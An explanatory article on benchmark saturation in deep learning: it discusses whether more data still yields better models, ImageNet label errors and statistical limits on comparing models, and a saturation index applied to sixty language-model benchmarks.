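# Benchmark saturation in deep learning, and whether more data still yields better models

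## Benchmarks, accuracy and the belief that more data is better

Deep learning is a way of building software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, as older software did. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or images with a scoring rule. Systems with quite different designs often reach nearly the same score, after which further gains become small. A system also usually scores higher when it learns from more examples. Many practitioners have turned this into a rule of thumb that more data makes a better model. The rule is older than the success of deep learning, and it combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

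### Training, testing and scoring

To train a network, engineers feed it an example, such as a photograph of a dog, and compare its output with the right answer. A procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of such steps the network gets most of its training examples right, but it may have memorised them. Engineers therefore score it on a test set that played no part in training.

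In *A Reflection on Learning from Data*, Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid (2019) describe the training and test sets as random samples from a single source. This supports the simplest argument for more data, which is that a larger training set is more likely to contain examples that resemble a given test item. The argument depends on the common source, so it may not hold when a model is trained on X-rays from one hospital and tested on X-rays from another.

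The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items that the model gets right. If a model names 870 of 1,000 photographs correctly, its accuracy is 87% and its error is 13%. Many image benchmarks use top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's highest-ranked answer.

Language models need a finer measure, because they predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and give every possible next token a probability. Their score is the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. With invented probabilities, and each word as one token:

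| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is (3.00 + 1.61 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.84. It is also called log-perplexity, because raising e to that power gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 17, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 17 tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If a better model doubled all three probabilities, its loss would fall by ln 2, to 2.15.

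Such an improvement might not change accuracy. If the model's top prediction after "I really like" is "it", then "chocolate" counts as a miss whether its probability is 2% or 4%. So loss can keep improving after accuracy has stopped improving. This is partly why the measure is now in the news. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published his company's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from these figures that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cautions that developers cut text into tokens differently and test on different data,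 which makes their losses hard to compare, and that the measure covers only the first stage of training.

That first stage, pretraining, is long, general training on a very large data set. Fine-tuning follows, on a smaller data set chosen for a particular purpose. A team might pretrain a network on millions of everyday photographs and then fine-tune it on a few thousand pictures of skin lesions. In Raschka's account of language models, the model acquires knowledge during pretraining, and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

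An architecture is the design of a network, meaning its layers and how they connect. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It increases with the size of the network and the amount of data processed, so a team that trains on ten times the data usually uses far more compute as well. If the model improves, it can be hard to tell whether the extra data or the extra compute caused the improvement.

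A learning curve plots test error or loss against the amount of training data. It normally falls steeply and then flattens towards an error floor. This is the error that remains however much data one adds, because some labels are wrong or because the outcome is unpredictable. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, give the example of a fair coin, which nobody can predict with an error below 50%, even after watching a billion tosses.

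### Three reasons why a score levels off

Suppose that three models, each newer than the last, take three tests of 1,000 questions. All the scores below are invented.

| Test | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model | What a closer look finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | Scores are the same on freshly written sums |
| Naming birds in photographs | 91.7% | 92.0% | 91.9% | The answer key is wrong for 80 photographs |
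| Legal puzzles | 61.5% | 62.3% | 61.9% | The key is right, and lawyers score 95% |

The models are level on every row. With 1,000 questions, chance moves a score of 62% by about 1.5 points either way (the standard error, √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000)), and two models would have to differ by about four points before the gap meant much. The reason the scores have levelled off is different on each test. The models have solved addition. The bird test's answer key is wrong on 8% of the questions, so a model that named every bird correctly would score 92%, and one that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the key's mistakes. The legal puzzles are the only test on which the models themselves have stopped improving.

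Flaws in a benchmark can also raise scores. If the right answer in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest option, models may learn to pick long answers and reach 99% without being able to do the task. That row would look like the addition row until somebody rewrote the options.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. In both, the best models can no longer be told apart, but their scores are near the ceiling on a saturated benchmark and far below it on a stagnated one. The addition test is saturated and the legal test is stagnated. The bird test is also saturated, but it looks stagnated at 92% to anyone who doesn't know about the 80 bad labels. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to draw in practice, because good estimates of a test's noise and ceiling are rare. Their own index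 uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it measures how close together the top scores are and cannot by itself distinguish these three cases. They warn against treating a task as solved because the top models cluster at a low score. Such a benchmark can begin to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, as models built for step-by-step reasoning have shown.

A model can score near the maximum even on very hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a 2026 model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out unfamiliar environments by exploring them. One model's high score does not make a benchmark saturated as Akhtar and colleagues define it, because their definition requires several models clustered near the maximum.

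### Where the belief came from

The case for more data goes back to work on a grammar checker at Microsoft Research. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) describe how they had limited time to improve the checker and decided to try more text before new learning algorithms or more sophisticated features.

The task was to pick the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The program gets a sentence with the word blanked out and chooses. Any well-edited text can serve as training data, because the right answer is already on the page. Even so, earlier work on the problem had used less than a million words. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, shows why nobody had felt much need for more. Over the first million words, the learning curve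 of the best algorithm then known begins to flatten, and a reader would conclude that only small gains were left.

Banko and Brill then collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested on a million words of the Wall Street Journal, which they had kept out of the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Three of their four algorithms weighed the words surrounding the gap. The fourth mostly counted which candidate had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. All four kept improving up to a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. The apparent plateau at a million words came from looking at too short a stretch of the learning curve.

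In the companion paper's best-known comparison, the worst algorithm, given about 20 million words, beat the best one given a million. With 10 million words, the crude counting method beat all its rivals' scores at one million. But it went from among the best at a million words to last at a billion, which showed that rankings on small datasets were a poor guide to performance on large ones.

Banko and Brill also found that more text made the mistakes of different algorithms more alike, which bears directly on why different designs end up with similar scores. They took two of the algorithms and measured how often one was right when the other was wrong. This fell from 26% of the time at a million words to 16% at a billion. Letting three algorithms vote helped on very small training sets, but it gained little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest.

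Five years later Google released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of public web pages. Google Research's announcement, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, carried the slogan "there's no data like more data". In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the idea famous with their essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that fields dealing with human behaviour should stop hoping for elegant theories like those of physics and use large data sets instead. Machine translation and speech recognition had done well, they wrote, because people translate and transcribe every day and leave behind huge numbers of worked examples. The successful systems were largely memorised tables of phrases, and simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less. The researchers accepted that the trillion-word collection was full of misspellings and fragments,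 but judged that its size outweighed these flaws.

The essay reports no controlled experiment of its own, and it describes the learning curve differently from Banko and Brill. Halevy and colleagues wrote of a threshold of sufficient data, giving the example of a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions. A threshold implies that at some point one has enough data, and according to Hammoudeh and colleagues, Norvig said as much in a 2010 lecture. He said he saw no further improvement past the threshold, and that in some cases results got worse, which he attributed to the quality of the added data.

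### Four claims inside the belief

Here f(d) is the score one algorithm reaches after training on an amount of data d, and d′ is a larger amount. Someone who says more data is better may mean any of the following.

- More data never hurts: f(d′) ≥ f(d).
- More data always helps: f(d′) > f(d).
- More data helps enough to be worth its cost: the gain f(d′) − f(d) is worth more than the extra data and compute.
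- More data matters more than the choice of algorithm: f(d′) > g(d), where g is the score of a better algorithm.

The claim that data never hurt is the weakest of these, and Banko and Brill's own paper contains a counterexample. Because free labels are rare, they tested whether a program could make its own. They trained it on a million correctly labelled words, used it to label more text, and trained again on everything. For "among" and "between", accuracy was 81.8% with the million words alone, but 53.2% after adding 500 million words with machine-made labels, barely better than guessing. When they kept only the labels on which ten versions of the program agreed, accuracy rose to 83.4% at 10 million words and then fell to 82.5%. With correct labels on the full billion words, it reached 90.2%. The kind of text was the same in all these runs and only the quality of the labels differed, which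 suggests that the claim needs at least the condition that the new data be as good as the old.

The claim that more data never hurts a model is weaker than the claim that it always helps, but the two are easily confused. Tucker and colleagues, who model what happens when AI needs less data, write that extra data will not decrease performance, but their formula requires performance to strictly increase. (They note that their assumptions are stronger than their argument requires.) The difference matters wherever there is an error floor, because more data can leave a model that has reached the floor no better and no worse. It also matters when the model is too small. Hammoudeh and colleagues cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos for the distinction between learners of fixed size, which stop improving, and learners that can grow with their data.

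Whether more data is worth its cost depends on how fast returns diminish, and on Banko and Brill's curves they diminish quickly. A thousandfold increase in text raised accuracy on "among" and "between" by 8.4 points. If the gain was even, each tenfold increase added 2.8 points, but going from 1 to 10 million words took 9 million extra words, while going from 100 million to a billion took 900 million. Accuracy cannot keep rising at that rate for long, as it would pass 100% within four more tenfold increases, and later work on learning curves mostly fits a power law to the error. When labels are not free, their cost also grows with the text. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the grammatical tags on a billion words by hand would cost $15 million at $10 an hour, and perhaps $200,000 if software could find the errors and group them so that one correction fixed ten.

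The claim about algorithms rests on a comparison in which an algorithm with 20 times as much text beat a better one. That was a good reason to gather more text in a field that had stayed at a million words for years, but it does not show that algorithms stop mattering once everyone has the same data. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the mistakes that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the word that pointed to the right answer had never occurred in the training text, so more text might have helped. Another 1% were errors in the newspaper itself, the only irreducible errors in the sample. In the remaining 42%, the few words around the gap did not settle the choice. For example, both "weather" and "whether" can come between "departments evaluate" and "reports", and one has to read on to know which is right. No amount of text would have fixed those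 mistakes in a program that looked only at neighbouring words. Fixing them required an algorithm that could use the whole sentence.

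## ImageNet: a benchmark on which accuracy levelled off

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. The ImageNet benchmark uses 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 for scoring. Researchers score models on these 50,000 images, called the validation set, because the labels of the official test set are not public. The answer key gives each image exactly one label, such as "pier" or "dough", and a model has to pick that label out of the thousand.

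An annual competition on this task ran from 2010 to 2017. It ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters reused at every position. It beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

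### From 56% to 91%

Top-1 accuracy had more room left. The scores up to 2019 in this table come from Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, and the last one from Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*

| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
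| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram photos | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 9.0% |

Accuracy rose by about seven points a year up to 2015 and by less than one point a year between 2019 and 2022. The models from 2018 onwards also learned from images outside ImageNet, such as those in Google's JFT-300M.

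The current record is less clear. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, still call EVA-02 the best-performing model on the benchmark. EVA-02 is a transformer, an architecture in which every part of the input can draw on every other part. It scores 91.3% in an audit the same Prague group published in August 2026, which excluded 1,886 images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. The highest published figure appears to be 93.6%, from *OmniVec2* (2025), which describes a network for images, video, text and 3D scans. The paper states the figure in one sentence and leaves the detailed results to a supplement, and neither Prague study tested the model. So the best score has risen by a few tenths of a point since 2022, or by 2.6 points if one accepts the OmniVec2 figure.

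Some flattening is inevitable because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The blogger srconstantin argued in 2017 that the negative logarithm of the error is a fairer scale, and found that ImageNet progress still looked linear on that scale. It has since slowed there too, with the yearly gain falling from 0.23 between AlexNet and ResNet-152 to 0.16 between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student, and 0.09 between Noisy Student and CoCa. The slowdown was recent enough that Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used ImageNet as their example of a benchmark with continuous growth. They also pointed out that mislabelled test items can lower the highest achievable score on a benchmark, which the logarithmic scale does not account for.

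### How many labels are wrong

The makers of ImageNet searched the web for pictures of a category, then paid workers to check whether each picture showed it. A worker asked only about "hammer" may well say yes to a picture of a whole toolkit, and "hammer" then becomes the only label counted as correct. Some categories also overlap almost completely, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images also occur in the training set, all with different labels.

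Estimates of the number of wrong labels vary a good deal. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) started with the probabilities that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave to each category. From these they estimated how often images of one category carry the label of another, and so roughly how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that many images, choosing those where the probability of another label most exceeded that of the given one. Five paid workers looked at each of the 5,440 flagged images, and the researchers counted a label as an error unless at least three workers confirmed it. This left 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set.

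This method misses label errors that the model does not flag. Experts checked a sample of unflagged images, spending over a minute on each where the workers had spent five seconds, and found a problem with 16% of them. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true rate of label errors nearer 20%. In more than half of the unflagged images with a problem, though, the given label was right and a second label also fitted. Whether these images count as errors depends largely on the definition.

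The most thorough count so far comes from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. They could consult the suggestions of several models. A third of the images turned out to have more than one valid label. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, and the paper's counts show how these divide up:

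| What the annotators found | Images |
|---|---|
| One category present, and the key names another | 2,763 |
| Several categories present, and the key names none of them | 1,387 |
| Nothing from the 1,000 categories present | 1,886 |
| Original label valid | 43,964 |

The annotators were not wildlife experts, and a second round of checking was still under way, so these numbers will shift a little.

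As in the invented bird test, a model that gave only correct answers would score at most 87.9%, or 43,964 images, because some of the labels are wrong. To reach that score, it would also have to choose the labelled object in every picture that shows several. Noisy Student passed this figure in 2019, so if the new annotations are about right, it and every model above it have matched some of the wrong labels.

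Volkov and colleagues report EVA-02's accuracy on each group of images, which lets us estimate how many wrong labels it matched. It matched about 43,940 original labels in all, but at most about 42,570 of those can be on images where the original label is valid. The other 1,370 or so matches must be with wrong labels. That is about a third of the 4,150 wrong labels in the table's first two rows, whereas guessing among 1,000 categories would match almost none. Some of these matches may be mistakes that both a model and a labeller would naturally make, such as confusing two near-identical desert snakes. But the training labels came from the same procedure, so a model can also learn the procedure's recurring errors.

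Beyer and colleagues had already found signs of this in 2020. They collected candidate labels from six varied models and had five people judge each candidate, which gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. A model counted as right if it named any of an image's labels. Pictures originally labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model choosing at random among the valid names would match the original label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Noisy Student, one of the best models at the time, scored 90.6% against the new labels and the original labels scored 90.0%, so the model agreed with the human judges slightly more often than the original labels did.

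Models that have not learned these habits score lower on the old labels. In the audit by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, scores 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones, while EVA-02 stays between 91.3% and 91.4%. In the earlier study by Kisel and colleagues, which covered 625 categories, new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7.

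Northcutt and colleagues report a larger reversal. When they corrected the labels, the ranking of 34 models on the full test hardly changed. But on the images whose labels they could correct, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The way they chose these images may explain part of the reversal. They counted an image as correctable if workers agreed with ResNet-50's suggested label, which favours models that resemble ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself rose to second.

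### What the best models still get wrong

Some of the remaining errors are real mistakes by the models. Vasudevan and colleagues examined ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion parameters that scores 89.5% on the original labels. It made 676 apparent mistakes on a subset of 20,000 images for which earlier experts had approved multiple labels. A panel of five reviewers, who looked up unfamiliar categories and discussed their disagreements, judged that 298 of these (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or labelling errors, and that the other 378 were real mistakes.

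Of the 378 real mistakes, 78% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. The panel rated about 40% of the 378 as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories. In one case the model labelled a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Counting only real mistakes, the model was wrong on about 1.9% of the images, compared with its official error of 10.5%. On 1,000 images that human experts had also labelled, it scored 97.8% and the best human 97.4%, although that person did better on man-made objects.

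ImageNet therefore looks saturated, with the top scores above what correct answers could get on the old labels. Models still make a small number of clear errors, which top-1 accuracy on those labels measures poorly. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. CoCa, which was not used to choose the images in that version of the set, got 42 of the 68 right, so there was still some progress in 2022.

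### How small a gap the test can detect

Chance adds a further limit. For a model with a true accuracy of 90% on 50,000 images, the formula from the 1,000-question example gives a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000) = 0.00134, or 0.13 points.

If two models' errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 0.134 points, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 × 0.134 = 0.19 points. The gap must exceed 1.96 times that, about 0.37 points, to pass the usual 95% threshold. In 2022 the leading scores were 90.5% for ViT-G, 90.7% for BASIC, 90.9% for Greedy Soups and 91.0% for CoCa. The top three were within 0.3 points of each other, which is below the threshold.

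The assumption of independence is too pessimistic, however. All models are tested on the same 50,000 images, and they tend to fail on the same hard or mislabelled ones. When two models are compared, only the images that exactly one of them gets right help to decide which is better. Suppose that, out of n images, only model A is right on b and only model B is right on c. The gap in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and if the models are equally good its standard error is √(b + c)/n.

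With independent errors at 90% accuracy, b + c would be about 9,000 images, and the formula gives the same 0.19 points as before. If b + c is only 2,000, the standard error falls to 0.09 points, and a gap of about 0.18 points is enough to be statistically significant. Statisticians call this paired comparison McNemar's test. It requires each model's answer to every image, which is a good reason for developers to publish those answers.

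The review by Vasudevan and colleagues gives a real example from the 20,000 images. Greedy Soups was right on 209 that ViT-3B got wrong, and wrong on 170 that ViT-3B got right. Its lead of 39 images is 2.0 times the paired standard error of √379 = 19.5, which just passes the threshold. Treating the two models' errors as independent would give 1.5 standard errors, which is below the threshold.

The labels affected the result more than chance did. When the panel checked the new answers from Greedy Soups, the model's error count fell from 341 to 249. That drop of 92 is more than twice the gap of 39 that had been barely detectable statistically. A paired test can show that one model matches the labels more often, but not whether it is better at recognising objects.

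### A fresh set of photographs

Researchers have compared their models on the same 50,000 images for more than a decade and kept the designs that scored best. Some of the gains could come from fitting the quirks of those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new test set in the same way as the original. They searched the photo site Flickr with similar queries and took only images uploaded in about the same period as the originals. At least ten paid workers then judged each candidate, following the original instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed the category.

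The researchers mixed some of the original validation images into these grids to measure how often workers selected an original image for its own category. They then drew 10,000 new images whose selection rates had a matching distribution, and removed any that were mislabelled.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on the whole. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for about one point, given 10,000 images. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

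new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

This is evidence against simple overfitting. The later models came out of more rounds of selection on the old images, so if selection had produced gains specific to those images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on new ones. Instead, they lost slightly less than the early models, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they would not detect overfitting that had inflated all the scores by the same amount.

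They suspect that the new images were harder. In a second version of the test set they kept only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. In a third version, made up of the images selected most often, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three versions have correct labels and come from the same pool of candidates. Beyer and colleagues note that later researchers traced the drop to a statistical bias in the replication.

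The experiment could not rule out the kind of overfitting that Beyer and colleagues describe. A new test set built by the original procedure has the same labelling patterns, so a model that has learned those patterns keeps its advantage. Vasudevan and colleagues examined 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on the new images and found that 47 were correct answers or had faulty labels, much as on the original images. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9%, below the 87.9% at which a model has to start matching wrong labels. Their result supports the view that progress up to about 2018 was real, but it provides little evidence about the rise from 88% to 91%.

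### Whether the ranking holds on other kinds of image

ImageNet scores measure how well a program sorts Flickr photographs into 1,000 categories, but they matter mainly because engineers use them to choose a design for other purposes. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) tested whether architectures that rank well on ImageNet also rank well on other data sets. They drew 500 convolutional architectures at random from a broad family, all needing a similar amount of computation per image, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other data sets. For each of the eight, they calculated a rank correlation with ImageNet. A value of 1 means the architectures rank in the same order on both data sets, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

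The correlation with ImageNet scores was 0.97 for classifying 291 insect species and about 0.5 for both skin lesions and coral reefs. It was zero for cracks in concrete, because nearly every design made almost no errors. It was −0.38 for natural scenes and −0.44 for spotting power lines, so choosing a design for those tasks by its ImageNet score would be worse than choosing at random. The average over the eight tasks was 0.19.

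The number of categories explains part of this. When Tuggener and colleagues compared each data set with a version of ImageNet cut down to a similar number of categories, the average rose to 0.51. The study covers only small convolutional networks with a very basic training procedure (ten passes over the data for ImageNet), so it doesn't show how the large models at the top of the table would rank.

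Most engineers fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than train one from scratch. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, Tuggener and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between performance on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on CIFAR-10 and found a strong positive correlation. Better ImageNet models seem to pass on better features even where their designs have no advantage when trained from scratch.

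CIFAR-10, however, consists of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six data sets of images collected for practical purposes, and tuned the training settings of each. They then fitted a line through the models above 70% on ImageNet. Its slope is the number of points gained on the task for each point gained on ImageNet.

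| Task | Training images | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, ten extra points on ImageNet bring a gain of half a point or less. This is no cause for concern on the satellite images, because that task is saturated and every model above 60% on ImageNet already scores over 98.5% on it.

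The eye-disease task is different, because the models had stopped improving well short of what was possible. Its score measures agreement with clinicians' grades, and 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues used larger inputs, extra data and more varied training images, made by altering the colours and geometry of the originals. With these changes, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached only 0.890. The winner of a public competition on the same data had reached 0.936. The more varied images alone raised the score by about 0.03.

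Fang and colleagues conjecture that a big enough model trained on enough web images will do well on any test that also comes from the web, but that this won't necessarily help with other kinds of images. They also tested CLIP models, which were pretrained on a more diverse collection of images. With the architecture held fixed, changing the pretraining data helped on the camera traps, the proteins and the cassava leaves, but did not clearly help on the other three tasks.

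## Sixty language-model benchmarks and how many are saturated

It took about ten years for the leading models on ImageNet to become hard to tell apart. Language-model benchmarks tend to reach that point in one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. To measure how widespread the problem is, Akhtar and colleagues collected the top scores on 60 text benchmarks, calculated a saturation index for each, and looked for features that the saturated ones share.

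The researchers started from 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model cards and technical reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept a benchmark if at least five of these documents used it, its scoring rules were clear, it contained only text, and it had a reasonably current leaderboard. They found two more by searching highly cited papers, then added tests of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones. The leaderboard rule could make saturation look rarer than it is, since developers tend to stop reporting a test once every model passes it.

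### The saturation index

Of the paper's two conditions for saturation, top models that are statistically alike and scores near the ceiling, the index measures only the first. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, and let m be the "effective" number of questions. Then

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

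Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n, where n is the number of questions, instead of to n as in the ordinary formula for the standard error. They do this because a few of the 60 benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and setting m to n would give those benchmarks standard errors so small that they would almost never count as saturated.

The choice of m can move a benchmark from very high saturation to low. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 1,000 questions. The two products under the root add up to 0.0736 + 0.0900 = 0.1636. With the default m of 31.6, the standard error is 0.072, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which is very high saturation. With m = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0128, R is 1.56 and the index is 0.09, which is low.

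The paper's own sensitivity analysis shows the same thing across all 60 benchmarks:

| Change to the default method | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the top three models, not the top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Use the full test size (m = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |
| Ignore test size (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues call the method stable because the ranking of the benchmarks by saturation hardly changes. They add that most benchmarks that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one. But only 11 of the 60 keep their category when m is the full test size, so any count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the square root.

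The paper's five detailed cases show how much. The last column here gives the index recalculated with the full test size, from the gaps and standard errors that Akhtar and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly refreshed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
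| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the 11.4-point gap is 8.7 standard errors by the ordinary formula but 1.2 by the default formula, which is below the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require to treat two models as different. The default formula therefore seems to overstate the noise. Even the ordinary formula overstates it somewhat, because it treats the models' errors as independent.

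Neither version captures the noise that comes from how models are tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the effect of rewording the prompt at 4% to 5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at about 2% on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Leaderboards also differ in how they run the models. A lead of two points may therefore mean little even on a very large test, which is perhaps a better argument for a cautious standard error than the one in the paper. The true degree of saturation probably lies between the two columns.

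The index also uses the best observed score as its ceiling, so saturated and stagnated benchmarks look alike. On MATH-500 the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, leaving almost no room for improvement. On LiveBench they cluster around 79%. The index puts both in its top category, although Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a likely case of stagnation. Their count of saturated benchmarks therefore includes some that have only stagnated.

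### What the sixty benchmarks showed

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The scores date from around the end of 2025, and some have changed since.

The paper has fairly weak evidence for its abstract's claim that saturation increases with benchmark age. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rises from 0.51 for the youngest group to 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend is not statistically significant, although age has one of the more consistent effects in a regression that includes the other features. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, though they say their analysis can't establish the cause. I find the high share of saturated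 benchmarks in the youngest group more striking than the increase with age.

Larger tests have lower indices, partly because of the formula. With the same two scores of 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 if the test has 100 questions, 0.78 if it has 10,000 and 0.46 if it has 100,000. Akhtar and colleagues conclude from this that tests should be bigger, which is still sound advice because a bigger test can detect smaller differences.

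They also found that benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy. But only four of the 60 were private. If private tests really saturated half as often as the rest, at 24% instead of 48%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the groups would look alike. They found no meaningful difference between answer formats either, and that comparison is better supported, with 28 multiple-choice or similar tests and 31 that ask for free-form answers.

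Several other patterns could be due to age alone. Multilingual benchmarks are less saturated than English-only ones, but they are also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that leaked into training data, are more saturated and about 21 months older. Tests written by experts, however, were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

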